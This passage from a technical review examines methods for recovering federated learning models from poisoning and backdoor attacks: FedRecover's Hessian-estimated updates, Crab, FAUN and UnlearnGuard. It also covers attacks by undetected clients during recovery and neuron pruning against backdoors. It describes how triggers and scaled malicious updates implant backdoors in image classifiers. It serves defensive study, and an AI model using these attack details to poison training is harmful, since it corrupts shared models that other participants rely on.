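In the example, the gradient *w* − 2 rises by 1 whenever the weight rises by 1, so *H* is 1. In round 2, the original weight was 3.20 and the stored gradient was 1.20. If the recovered weight is 1.50, the formula gives 1.20 + (1.50 − 3.20) = −0.50, the gradient an honest client would compute at 1.50. A server that made this correction every round would reproduce the train-from-scratch column without asking the clients for anything.

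The difficulty is that *H* depends on the client's private data, so the server has to estimate it.

### Estimating the Hessian with L-BFGS

With one weight, a single exact gradient is enough to find *H*. In round 1, the server asks an honest client for its gradient at the recovered weight of 1, and the client returns −1. The client's stored gradient, at a weight of 2, was 0. The gradient changed by −1 when the weight changed by −1, so *H* is 1.

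A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The server doesn't need all of them, only the product of the Hessian and one vector, $v=\hat w_t-\bar w_t$. L-BFGS, a standard algorithm in optimisation, can approximate this product from a few recent comparisons like the one above. Each comparison consists of a difference between models, Δ*w*, and the resulting difference between a client's gradients, Δ*g*. With only one comparison, the approximation is

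$$\tilde H v=\sigma\left(v-\frac{\Delta w\cdot v}{\Delta w\cdot\Delta w}\,\Delta w\right)+\frac{\Delta g\cdot v}{\Delta g\cdot\Delta w}\,\Delta g,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\Delta g\cdot\Delta w}{\Delta w\cdot\Delta w}$$

If *v* equals Δ*w*, the bracket is zero and the approximation gives Δ*g*, the change the server observed. In other directions, it relies largely on σ, the steepness measured along Δ*w*.

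Suppose a model has two weights, and changing the first by 1 changed the gradient by (2, 1), so σ is 2. The formula predicts that changing the second weight by 1 will change the gradient by (1, 2.5). The 1 is correct because a Hessian is symmetric and the server has already seen how the first weight affects the second entry of the gradient. The 2.5 is a guess, and the true value might be 6.

Cao and colleagues keep two comparisons per client for models with hundreds of thousands of weights, so the server has measured almost none of the possible directions. The estimates can still be good if the recovered model continues to differ from the original in roughly the same directions as in recent rounds. The formula also assumes that each client computes its gradient on all its data. In most of the experiments, clients use random batches of 32 examples, so part of Δ*g* may be sampling noise.

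The method comes from centralised training. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) used stored gradients and L-BFGS to retrain a model quickly after deleting up to 1% of its training examples. It was up to 6.5 times as fast as ordinary retraining for logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, but only about 1.4 times as fast for a small neural network. For the network, it computed exact gradients throughout the first quarter of training, in every second step after that, and wherever the loss failed a convexity test.

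FedRecover relies on the estimates much more heavily. It removes 20% or more of the clients, estimates nine rounds out of ten, and doesn't test for convexity. However, it calculates a separate Hessian approximation for each client. FLDetector, which uses the same kind of estimate to spot inconsistent clients, shares one approximation among all of them. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one during recovery could produce a model close to random guessing.

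### When the clients still have to compute

Errors in the estimates can accumulate over hundreds of rounds, so the server sometimes asks the remaining clients for exact updates.

During warm-up, the first 20 rounds of recovery, every client computes its updates exactly, which gives the server its first comparisons for L-BFGS. These soon become outdated as the model changes, so clients also compute exact updates every tenth round after that. Cao and colleagues call this periodic correction. It moves the model by a true update and refreshes the comparisons. The last five rounds, called final tuning, are also exact so that training doesn't end on a bad estimate.

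The remaining safeguard, abnormality fixing, applies to individual clients. If any entry of a client's estimated update exceeds a threshold τ, the server discards the estimate and asks that client for the exact update. To choose τ, the server finds the value that only one entry in a million exceeded in each round of the remaining clients' stored updates. It sets τ to the largest of these values. With 80 clients and 250,000 weights, a round has 20 million entries, so 20 may exceed that round's value.

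Cao and colleagues tested recovery from an untargeted attack with these safeguards removed one at a time. FedRecover can't run without warm-up. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records. The saving is the average share of rounds in which a client had nothing to compute.

| Version | MNIST, test error | MNIST, saving | Purchase, test error | Purchase, saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No periodic correction | 37% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
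| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 88% | 18% | 86% |
| Full FedRecover | 7% | 88% | 13% | 86% |

Periodic correction matters most on both datasets. On MNIST, it requires about 200 rounds of work from the clients, and the error stayed almost constant when corrections were up to ten rounds apart, but eventually rose at longer intervals. *FedUHB* (Jiang, Tan and Lam, 2024) reported an accuracy of only about 30% for FedRecover on CIFAR-10, but with periodic correction switched off to study L-BFGS by itself. That result confirms the need for correction but doesn't test the full method.

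To test whether the estimated rounds help, Cao and colleagues skipped them and ran only the scheduled exact rounds. The results below are for MNIST after a backdoor attack, with test error first and ASR second.

| Averaging rule | Exact rounds only | FedRecover |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 52% / 18% | 6% / 0% |
| Median | 68% / 8% | 10% / 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 61% / 15% | 9% / 1% |

The estimated rounds clearly contribute most of the training. But the comparison puts the version without them at a disadvantage, because each exact round trains on only one batch of 32 examples per client, at a low learning rate. A server could make more progress in the same number of rounds by asking clients to train for longer in each.

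### What the clients save

The MNIST training lasted 2,000 rounds. Leaving out the 20 warm-up rounds and the 5 final ones, 1,975 remain, and a correction every tenth round adds 197 exact rounds. Each client therefore computes in

20 + 197 + 5 = 222

rounds and saves 1 − 222/2,000, or 88.9%, compared with train-from-scratch. This ignores abnormality fixing, which usually adds little. In one backdoor experiment, individual clients saved between 88.5% and 88.9%, so the fixes cost each of them at most about eight more rounds. After the untargeted attack the savings shrank as the clients' data became less alike, because more of the estimates exceeded the threshold.

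The 89% also depends on how train-from-scratch is run. Cao and colleagues had each client train on a single batch per round, whereas clients in ordinary FedAvg usually make several passes over their data to reduce communication. With up to about 30 batches per round, train-from-scratch still needed more rounds than FedRecover to converge. With 50, it needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, but the clients did more than 30 times as much computing. Train-from-scratch with long local training might therefore suit clients with fast processors and slow connections.

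### How far the recovered model can be from the reference

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the train-from-scratch model $w_t$. They assume that each client's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction and so has a single minimum. They also assume that the curvature is at most *L*, that the error of an estimated update is at most *M*, and that the learning rate η exceeds neither 1/μ nor 1/*L*. Finally, they assume that the server uses FedAvg without abnormality fixing and has found every malicious client.

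Write $d_t$ for the distance between the two models in round *t*. If both take a step with exact gradients, *g* for the recovered model and *h* for the reference, the squared distance after the step is

$$d_t^2-2\eta\,(\hat w_t-w_t)\cdot(g-h)+\eta^2\|g-h\|^2$$

The middle term contains the same product twice. Strong convexity makes one copy at least $\mu d_t^2$. The limit on curvature makes the other at least $\|g-h\|^2/L$, which is enough to cancel the last term when η ≤ 1/*L*. What remains is at most $(1-\eta\mu)\,d_t^2$, so an exact round brings the models closer by a factor of $\rho=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$ or better. (The argument is the same when the gradients are averages over clients.) An estimated round can add an error of up to η*M*:

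$$d_{t+1}\le\rho\,d_t+\eta M$$

Applying this repeatedly from the start gives

$$d_t\le\rho^t d_0+\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\eta M$$

The effect of the initial distance fades, while the estimation errors add up to a limit of η*M*/(1 − ρ), or roughly 2*M*/μ when ημ is small. For example, if η is 0.1, μ is 0.2, *M* is 0.01 and the models start 1.0 apart, the bound falls to 0.43 after 100 rounds and 0.10 after 1,000, where it stays. If the estimates were perfect, *M* would be zero and the two models would converge.

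The result is less applicable to FedRecover in practice than it might appear. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes that every attacker is detected, although real detectors miss some. The bound also takes the accuracy of the estimates as given, although that accuracy is the main uncertainty. It treats every round as estimated, so it doesn't depend on the number of warm-up rounds or the interval between corrections. Counting one round in ten as exact would lower the limit by only about a tenth. In the experiments, however, periodic correction reduced the error on MNIST from 37% to 7%, presumably because fresh comparisons make the later estimates more accurate. The theory omits this effect because it holds *M* fixed.

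### Results on four datasets

The case for FedRecover on neural networks therefore depends on experiments. Cao and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, which divides customers into 100 classes, and HAR, which contains smartphone sensor readings labelled with activities such as walking or sitting. HAR comes from 30 real people, each of whom became one client, and the other datasets each had 100 simulated clients. The server combined updates using FedAvg, the median or the trimmed mean. Usually 20% of the clients were malicious, and they attacked in every round.

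In the backdoor attack, the malicious clients poisoned their data to make the model classify inputs containing a trigger as class 0. On MNIST, the trigger was a patch of white pixels in the bottom right corner, and the clients multiplied their updates by ten. The untargeted Trim attack used updates designed to move the average as far as possible from its value without the attack.

FedRecover came close to train-from-scratch in test error and ASR across the datasets, averaging rules and attacks. In one of the harder cases, 40 of the 100 MNIST clients were malicious and the server used the trimmed mean. It dropped the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each weight, too few to remove 40 attackers, and the backdoor worked on every attempt. Both FedRecover and train-from-scratch then lowered the ASR from 1.00 to 0.01, with a test error of 0.07. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work of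 training from scratch. The two methods also performed similarly when the data differed more across clients. At the most uneven settings, both had a high test error because the averaging rules worked badly on such data.

A test error of 7% is high for MNIST, though. The backdoored MNIST models in the pruning experiments of Wu, Zhu and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy on clean data. With one small batch per round, even the reference model in the FedRecover experiments may not have finished learning. An estimate good enough to match it might not match a better model.

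Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, compared the methods with a more accurate reference, a model retrained without the attackers. They used 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, with evenly distributed MNIST data, and trained for 200 rounds with five local passes per round. The retrained model had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an ASR of 0.3%. FedRecover also removed the backdoor, with an ASR of 0.5%, but its clean accuracy was only 90.4%.

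Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to tune FedRecover. Their setting also doesn't suit FedRecover, because after five passes over the data, a client's update combines gradients from many slightly different models, while the correction formula treats the update as a single gradient at the shared model. But clients often train for several passes in practice, so the 7.4-point loss is a serious reason for caution about using FedRecover with ordinary FedAvg.

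### Missed attackers and wrongly accused clients

FedRecover starts from a list of malicious clients, and the methods used to detect them make mistakes. Cao and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients missed and the share of honest clients wrongly flagged, each from 0 to 50%, after the Trim attack on MNIST. With 20 malicious and 80 honest clients, missing 40% of the malicious ones leaves 8 attackers in the recovery, and wrongly flagging 50% of the honest ones removes 40 of them.

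FedRecover's test error stayed almost identical to that of train-from-scratch, except with FedAvg when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. The savings for clients also stayed about the same. This shows that FedRecover itself adds little damage when the list of attackers is wrong, but the rebuilt model may still contain the backdoor, since train-from-scratch includes the missed attackers too. Overall test error can also hide the harm from false accusations. If the accused clients hold most of the truck images, as in the earlier example, both methods produce a model trained on few truck images.

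Cao and colleagues attribute the good results to the small number of exact rounds, which gives an undetected attacker few chances to send new malicious updates. But the server also estimates that attacker's updates in all the other rounds, and it starts each estimate from a stored malicious update. The old attack can therefore continue through the estimates even if the attacker never sends another update.

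They also tested a backdoor attack on MNIST with the trimmed mean when detection had missed some attackers. The remaining attackers enlarged their updates to compensate for those removed, so if 5 of 20 were left, each would multiply its update by 40 instead of 10. The ASR stayed low and the test error rose slightly. The trimmed mean may explain much of this result because, unlike FedAvg, it discards enough extreme values to exclude a handful of attackers even without FedRecover.

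### Fine-tuning on clean examples instead

If the server had clean data, it could fine-tune the poisoned model on that data instead of rebuilding it. Cao and colleagues tried this on MNIST, with 100 passes over the clean examples. They needed about 1,000 examples to get a test error and ASR comparable to FedRecover's. That is under 2% of the 60,000 training images, but a federated server may have no clean examples.

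The examples also have to resemble the clients' data. When the 1,000 images contained the ten digits in very different proportions from the training set, the fine-tuned model's test error was much higher. A server that collects its own examples can't easily check whether their proportions match the clients' data, because it doesn't see that data.

This comparison covers only the simplest kind of repair. Cao and colleagues didn't compare FedRecover with pruning. ANP and RNP, the pruning methods tested on CIFAR-10, used 500 clean images.

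### What the server pays

FedRecover moves work from the clients to the server, which has to store every update and later calculate the estimates. Cao and colleagues calculate that the server would need about 100 TB of extra storage if one million clients each took part in 100 rounds on average to train ResNet-20, a small image network. That allows 1 MB for each of the 100 million updates, enough for 250,000 weights at four bytes each, which is plausible for ResNet-20.

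Storage grows in proportion to model size. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so each update would take 44 MB, and the same million clients would need 4,400 TB.

Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 GB of storage in their experiments. For MNIST, 100 clients send 200,000 updates over 2,000 rounds, so 200 GB allows 1 MB per update. The Purchase network has about 718,000 weights, so storing 100 clients' updates over 1,000 rounds at four bytes per weight would take 287 GB, which is more than the reported maximum. The researchers may have stored the numbers in a more compact form or kept fewer of them.

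The FedRecover paper probably overstates the computation needed for each estimate. It describes the work as growing with the square of the number of weights, which for 250,000 weights and two comparisons would be about 125 billion operations. But L-BFGS never builds the full Hessian, and needs only sums and products of vectors with one entry per weight. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, whose L-BFGS code FedRecover uses, calculate that the work grows in proportion to the number of weights. Their formula gives a little over 3 million operations for the same case.

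Other researchers have found FedRecover slower per round than retraining. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured 2.67 seconds per round for FedRecover on MNIST, compared with 1.47 for retraining. On CIFAR-10, the times were 15.14 and 12.14 seconds. They also saw frequent extreme values in FedRecover's loss during recovery.

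In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, recovery took 744 seconds with FedRecover and 406 with retraining. They used FedRecover's default settings, which require 42 exact rounds out of 200 if no abnormalities need fixing. At the speed of retraining, those rounds would take about 85 seconds. The other 158 rounds must have taken about 4 seconds each, twice as long as an exact round.

The savings that Cao and colleagues report count only the clients' work, so these times don't contradict them. Both timing tests were simulations with 20 clients and small models, so the clients trained quickly and the server's calculations made up much of the total time. In a real recovery, the server would also have to wait for slow phones and connections in every exact round. Having a tenth as many exact rounds could therefore make FedRecover faster overall, though neither test measured this.

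The archive is also a privacy risk. Cao and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the server. They argue that an intruder present before training began could copy the updates as they arrived, whether or not the server stored them. But they accept that someone who broke in after training would find a complete record of every client's updates.

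## Recovery with less storage, and recovery under attack

FedRecover's weaknesses are that the server has to store every update and restart from the initial model, and that it treats the clients left after detection as honest. Crab and FAUN reduce the storage and shorten the recovery, while UnlearnGuard is meant to withstand malicious clients that the server failed to detect.

### Crab: keeping part of the history

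Jiang and colleagues observed that some training rounds change the model much more than others, and that malicious clients have little effect on it in the first few rounds. In their method, Crab, the server therefore keeps only the more important updates and restarts from a model partway through the original training.

To choose the rounds, the server divides training into windows, each ending when the model's loss has fallen by 10%. For each round in a window, the server compares the model's predictions before and after the round using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest differences. From each of those rounds, it keeps the 70% of client updates closest in direction to the average update.

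That leaves 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the updates. In Cao and colleagues' example of a million clients training ResNet-20, storage would fall from about 100 TB to 42 TB. The server also needs temporary space for all the updates in the current window, because it can't choose which to keep until the window ends.

The formulas for choosing rounds use the model's loss and predictions on the full training data, which a federated server can't access. The server would need its own examples or help from the clients. Choosing clients by their similarity to the average also favours clients with typical data. If a few clients hold most of the truck images, Crab may often discard their updates. It then leaves those clients out of the corresponding recovery rounds, because it averages only over clients with stored updates.

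### Where Crab restarts

Once the server knows which clients are malicious, it looks for the latest stored model that they had not affected much. For stored round *k*, let $I_k$ be the weighted average of the stored updates minus the average from the previous stored round, and let $I_k^-$ be the same quantity without the malicious clients. The server restarts from the latest round *j* for which

$$\sum_{k\le j}\|I_k-I_k^-\|\;\le\;\beta\sum_{k\le j}\|I_k^-\|$$

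The left side adds up how far the malicious clients moved the average. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.3. With the invented totals below, the server would restart from round 4.

| Stored round | Total shift by malicious clients | Total influence of honest clients | 30% of that influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.71 |
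| 5 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 1.95 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy after recovery only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5%. Accuracy fell noticeably at 0.9, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the attack had already affected the model at that restart point.

Training lasted 40 rounds in the Crab experiments. Crab restarted from between rounds 5 and 7 when few clients were malicious, and from between rounds 2 and 3 when half were, so restarting there instead of at the beginning saved little. Most of the saving came from skipping the 40% of rounds that the server hadn't stored. The later start should help more if an attack begins late in training.

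### What Crab saves

During recovery, the honest clients train on the current model once for each stored round after the restart point. The server keeps the direction of a client's new update $\hat u$ but gives it the length of the stored update $\bar u$:

$$\tilde u=\|\bar u\|\,\frac{\hat u}{\|\hat u\|}$$

If the stored update has length 2 and the new one is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the server scales the new one to length 2 and uses (1.2, 1.6). Crab takes this scaling step from FedEraser, an earlier method that stores updates at fixed intervals.

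Crab reduces the server's storage, but it doesn't estimate any updates, so clients have to compute them in every recovery round. After 2,000 rounds of training, recovery could take up to 1,200 rounds of client work, compared with 222 for FedRecover. The two are close after 40 rounds of training, when Crab needs at most 24 rounds and FedRecover's default settings would require 26 exact rounds.

Jiang and colleagues measured 0.68 seconds per recovery round for Crab on MNIST, less than half the time of a retraining round. On CIFAR-10, a round took 11.64 seconds with Crab and 12.14 seconds with retraining, so the time saved there comes almost entirely from running fewer rounds.

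Crab reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 10% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A clean model would have about the same ASR, because Jiang and colleagues included images that truly belong to the target class. The ASR was closer to 15% when the server kept only 30% of the rounds. Crab did less well on clean accuracy. When half the MNIST clients were malicious, accuracy was 46.7% before recovery, 88.1% after Crab and 93.3% after retraining.

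### What Crab's certificate guarantees

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery "certified" because they derive a limit on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. Let $\hat w_r$ be the model after *r* rounds of Crab, $w_\tau$ the model after the corresponding τ rounds of retraining, and $w_s$ the model from which Crab restarts. The limit is

$$\|\hat w_r-w_\tau\|\le\sqrt{\eta\Big[(F(w_s)-F^*)(r+\tau)+\frac{L}{2}\eta^2G^2\Big(r\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\sigma_k^2+\tau\Big)\Big]}$$

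Here *F* is the loss, *F*\* is its minimum, η is the learning rate, and $\sigma_k$ reflects how much the server rescaled the updates in round *k*. The proof assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate, that its curvature is at most *L*, and that the clients' gradients are unbiased and have norm at most *G*. It doesn't require the loss to be strongly convex, as FedRecover's bound does.

However, the guarantee is weak. The proof bounds how far each of the two models can move from its starting point and adds the distances, so the bound grows as training continues. If η is 0.005 and the loss at the start is 2 above its minimum, the first term of the bound alone is 0.77 for *r* = 20 and τ = 40, and 1.10 for twice as many rounds. FedRecover's bound instead approaches a fixed value.

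The proof also starts both models from $w_s$, although real retraining would start from the initial model. If $w_s$ already contains part of the backdoor, both models inherit it, so the distance between them doesn't reveal it. The last step of the 2024 preprint's proof also mistakenly replaces the sum of two square roots with the square root of the sum, which is smaller (√9 + √16 is 7, but √25 is 5), so the printed limit is too low.

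### FAUN: reversing the attackers' latest updates

FAUN, the method that Zhao and colleagues tested against FedRecover, starts from the poisoned model. It uses the last ten updates from each malicious client, on the assumption that an attacker keeps pushing the model in much the same direction. The server also needs a small set of clean examples, called the proxy dataset.

For malicious client *i*, the server averages the ten updates to get $\bar g_i$. It then searches for a small extra change $\delta_i$, of length at most ε, that solves

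$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(\hat w-\bar g_i-\delta_i)$$

where $\hat w$ is the current model and *L* is its loss on the proxy dataset. The server averages $\bar g_i+\delta_i$ over the malicious clients and subtracts the result from the model, while also applying new updates from the honest clients. It does this for ten rounds, and honest clients then train the model as usual for another 40.

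Subtracting $\bar g_i$ reverses the attackers' recent work if the stored updates are changes to the weights. But the paper defines them as gradients, which ordinary training already subtracts, so under that definition FAUN would repeat the attack. The reason for subtracting $\delta_i$ is less clear. Zhao and colleagues say this cancels the attackers' worst-case effect, which they describe $\delta_i$ as capturing. But the server chooses $\delta_i$ because subtracting it raises the loss on clean examples, so doing so should make the model worse at its ordinary task until honest training repairs it. In their experiments, accuracy did depend mainly on the later training.

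Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. The trigger for AG News was a rare word. Six of the 20 clients were malicious. The table lists clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| Dataset | Poisoned model | FAUN | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% / 99.8% | 97.3% / 0.5% | 97.8% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% / 88.2% | 84.4% / 1.3% | 84.5% / 0.2% |
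| AG News | 88.6% / 44.2% | 90.2% / 2.7% | 90.3% / 0.7% |

Two rounds of subtraction brought the ASR below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. After the full procedure, the ASR stayed below 3% for every share of malicious clients tested, with both even and non-IID data.

The next table compares the methods on MNIST, with storage calculated for 20 clients and 200 rounds. FAUN uses only the malicious clients' updates, but the server doesn't know which clients are malicious until they are detected, so it has to keep the last ten updates from every client.

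| Method | Updates stored | Clean accuracy | ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FedRecover | 4,000 | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 s |
| Crab | 1,680 | 93.7% | 0.8% | 338 s |
| FAUN | 200 | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |

FAUN beats the other recovery methods on every measure here, but Zhao and colleagues designed it, and they say the other methods all started from scratch. Crab is supposed to restart from a later point, so Zhao and colleagues may have tested it without that feature.

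FAUN also depends on the attackers being active shortly before detection. A client that planted a backdoor early and then behaved honestly would leave ten ordinary updates in the archive, and subtracting them would not target the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the server has found every malicious client. FAUN repairs a poisoned model instead of building a new one, so some of the backdoor may remain even when the ASR is low. Min and colleagues found that backdoors persisted in this way in pruned models, which quickly relearned them from a few triggered examples.

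Storing fewer updates leaves less for an intruder to copy. *PDLRecover* (2025) addresses the privacy risk directly by having each client calculate its part of the recovery from private information. The clients then rebuild the model together without revealing what each contributed. The method still relies on historical data, which its developers want to change by reducing that dependence.

### When some of the remaining clients are malicious

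FedRecover needs exact updates from clients in some rounds, which gives undetected attackers a chance to interfere. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on this step in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*. They trained an MNIST model with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and removed those 20 before recovery. Of the 80 remaining clients, 20% then attacked the recovery. Such clients can behave honestly during the original training, in which case a detector that examines their past updates cannot identify them.

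The table shows the ASR after a backdoor attack on the original training. The UnlearnGuard column covers both versions of the defence that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Averaging rule | Original model | FedRecover, no new attack | FedRecover under attack | UnlearnGuard under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99% | 0% | 98% | 0–1% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

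With FedAvg, the attack cancelled the recovery almost completely. The resulting model had a test error of only 4%, so checking its clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

In Cao and colleagues' tests with missed attackers, FedRecover kept the ASR low, but they used the trimmed mean, which also kept the ASR at 3% for Wang and colleagues. The FedAvg result suggests that much of this protection came from the averaging rule. A few exact rounds can have a lasting effect because the server also uses a client's exact updates to estimate its later ones.

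Retraining isn't necessarily safer than FedRecover. The server would collect updates from the same undetected malicious clients in every round, and 20 malicious clients out of 100 were enough to backdoor the original FedAvg model. Wang and colleagues report retraining results only for the case without a new attack, so their experiments don't show whether FedRecover is more vulnerable.

Attackers can also misuse requests to remove data. In *BadFU* (2025), a malicious client activates a dormant backdoor by asking the server to forget the examples that had been suppressing it.

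### UnlearnGuard's two checks

UnlearnGuard estimates updates as FedRecover does, but without regularly scheduled corrections. After five initial rounds of exact updates, the server requests an exact update from a client only if the estimate for that client fails a check. The method has two versions, which use different checks.

UnlearnGuard-Dist checks distance. It compares the estimated update $\hat g_t$ with the client's stored updates $\bar g$ from the current round and the five before it, and accepts the estimate if

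$$\max_{a}\|\hat g_t-\bar g_a\|\;\le\;\max_{a,b}\|\bar g_a-\bar g_b\|$$

The server accepts the estimate only if it is no farther from any stored update than the two most different stored updates are from each other. For a single weight, the estimate must therefore lie within the range of the stored values. If those values run from 0.8 to 1.3, the server accepts 1.25 and rejects 1.5.

Small updates can pass this check even if they point the wrong way, so UnlearnGuard-Dir checks direction. It's supposed to accept an estimate only if it points in a similar direction to the client's past updates. The server then rescales the estimate to the median length of the recent stored updates. But the printed condition is

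$$\max_{a}\cos(\hat g_t,\bar g_a)\;\le\;\max_{a,b}\cos(\bar g_a,\bar g_b)$$

This condition limits how similar the directions can be, so it would accept an estimate that points the opposite way. As printed, it can't reject any estimate, because *a* and *b* can be the same round, which makes the right side 1, the largest possible cosine. The experiments may have used a different condition.

It's therefore hard to tell why UnlearnGuard works. Both checks test the server's own estimates. When an estimate fails, the server asks the client for an exact update, and a malicious client can then attack. UnlearnGuard may protect the model mostly because the server asks for exact updates less often. Wang and colleagues don't report how many the server requested. If it requested very few, the low error would be surprising, since FedRecover did badly on MNIST without periodic correction.

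UnlearnGuard also helped against untargeted attacks. When attackers tried to damage accuracy during training and then interfered with recovery, FedRecover's test error was between 23% and 39%, depending on the averaging rule. UnlearnGuard-Dist reduced it to between 7% and 14%, and UnlearnGuard-Dir to between 6% and 9%. The error was much the same against an attacker who knew the checks, at most 16% for UnlearnGuard-Dist and 8% for UnlearnGuard-Dir. Wang and colleagues did not report the ASR of a backdoor under that attack.

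All these results come from MNIST, a limitation Wang and colleagues attribute to lack of space. Success on handwritten digits often doesn't carry over to harder images, as the multi-metric filter's failure on house numbers showed. The theory doesn't establish that UnlearnGuard would work on harder images either, because its bound has the same form as FedRecover's and assumes a strongly convex loss and the detection of every malicious client. UnlearnGuard also keeps the full archive, which took up to 200 GB in these experiments.

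### When a server needs recovery at all

In the MNIST experiment, a server that used the median or trimmed mean from the start had almost no backdoor to remove. With 20% of clients malicious, the ASR was 1% under either rule, compared with 99% under FedAvg. Both rules were less accurate than FedAvg without an attack, with a test error of 6% rather than 4%, and the backdoor attack raised the median's error to 9%.

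A server that expects few attackers and a task as easy as MNIST could reasonably use one of these rules instead of keeping an archive. But the trimmed mean failed when Cao and colleagues made 40% of the MNIST clients malicious, and the median hardly lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 in the retest by Ding and colleagues.

The rules were also much less effective against the untargeted attack on MNIST, which raised the test error to 41% under the median and 20% under the trimmed mean. Recovery is still useful in all these cases, as long as the server can identify the attackers. If it may have missed some, it should avoid plain averaging during recovery too.

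## Whether a backdoor sits in neurons the model can spare

Recovery needs a list of attackers. A server without one can still prune, but pruning works only if the backdoor and the model's ordinary function use different neurons.

To state this assumption precisely, let *S* be a set of neurons and $f_{-S}$ the model *f* with those neurons set to zero. The backdoor is separable within an accuracy budget *b* if some set *S* satisfies both

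$$\text{CA}(f)-\text{CA}(f_{-S})\le b\quad\text{and}\quad \text{ASR}(f_{-S})\le a$$

where CA is clean accuracy and *a* is the ASR that the same trigger achieves on a model without a backdoor.

The definition requires only that such a set exists. Pruning by dormancy also assumes that the neurons in *S* are the least active on clean inputs, so that the defender reaches them before the budget runs out. When pruning fails, either no such set exists or the ranking put useful neurons ahead of those in the set. Testing every set to find out which is infeasible, since a layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² subsets.

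### Two curves that look the same to the defender

The invented figures below show two backdoored models as a defender prunes more of a layer. In one model the backdoor has its own neurons, and in the other it uses neurons the model also needs to process clean images.

| Share pruned | Clean accuracy, both models | ASR, separate neurons | ASR, shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 99% | 99% |
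| 20% | 91.9% | 98% | 99% |
| 40% | 91.5% | 40% | 98% |
| 60% | 90.5% | 3% | 96% |
| 70% | 88.0% | 2% | 90% |
| 80% | 75.0% | 1% | 68% |
| 90% | 40.0% | 1% | 30% |

A defender willing to lose 4 points of accuracy stops pruning at 70% in both cases. If the backdoor has separate neurons, this is the right policy, and stopping at 40% to protect accuracy leaves a trigger that works on two attempts in five. If the neurons are shared, the defender loses 4 points of accuracy for almost no benefit and would do better not to prune. The defender can't tell which policy is right from the accuracy column, because its long flat stretch shows only that clean classification doesn't need all the neurons, not that the backdoor was using the spare ones.

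A small calculation shows how a shared backdoor can survive so much pruning. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 neurons and classifies an image as "truck" if the total is positive and "deer" if it is negative. A truck image without the trigger scores +4. Adding the trigger lowers the score by 6, to −2, so the network classifies the image as "deer".

If the trigger's −6 comes from ten neurons that are inactive on clean images, removing them brings the triggered truck back to +4. But if all 100 neurons contribute equally to both the +4 and the −6, removing half of them leaves +2 for the clean truck and 2 − 3 = −1 for the triggered one, so the trigger still works. Real neurons contribute unevenly, so at this smaller margin the network will also start to misclassify some clean trucks.

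### Recent tests in which pruning failed

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) attacked spiking neural networks, whose neurons stay silent until their accumulated input crosses a threshold and then send a brief pulse. The networks take input from cameras that record when each pixel gets brighter or darker. The trigger changes only the timing of these events, for example by squeezing a whole recording into one of 16 time slots. The attack is "clean-label", meaning the attacker alters only training examples that truly belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

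They trained a convolutional network and a small transformer on each of three datasets, with three runs per combination. They ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by average firing rate on 2,000 clean samples. Then they pruned those with the lowest rates first, about 1% of the layer at a time, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The table gives the drop in ASR in percentage points, with the standard error over the three runs.

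| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 0 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | 25 ± 14 | 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | 12 ± 11 | 28 ± 27 |

Riaño and colleagues attribute the two largest drops to differences between runs. In the three combinations where pruning changed nothing, the trigger that squeezes recordings had a 100% success rate in every run. It was less reliable in the other three, so pruning may have weakened only backdoors that were already weak.

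They explain the failure by saying that clean-label poisoning doesn't edit the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already activate. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole reason, because poisoning data with false labels doesn't edit the weights directly either. More plausibly, training can attach the trigger to neurons that already recognise the target class, because every poisoned recording really belongs to that class.

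The backdoor could also have had its own neurons in an earlier layer that the pruning didn't cover. Those neurons might detect the altered timing and then activate the target class's ordinary neurons, which the model needs.

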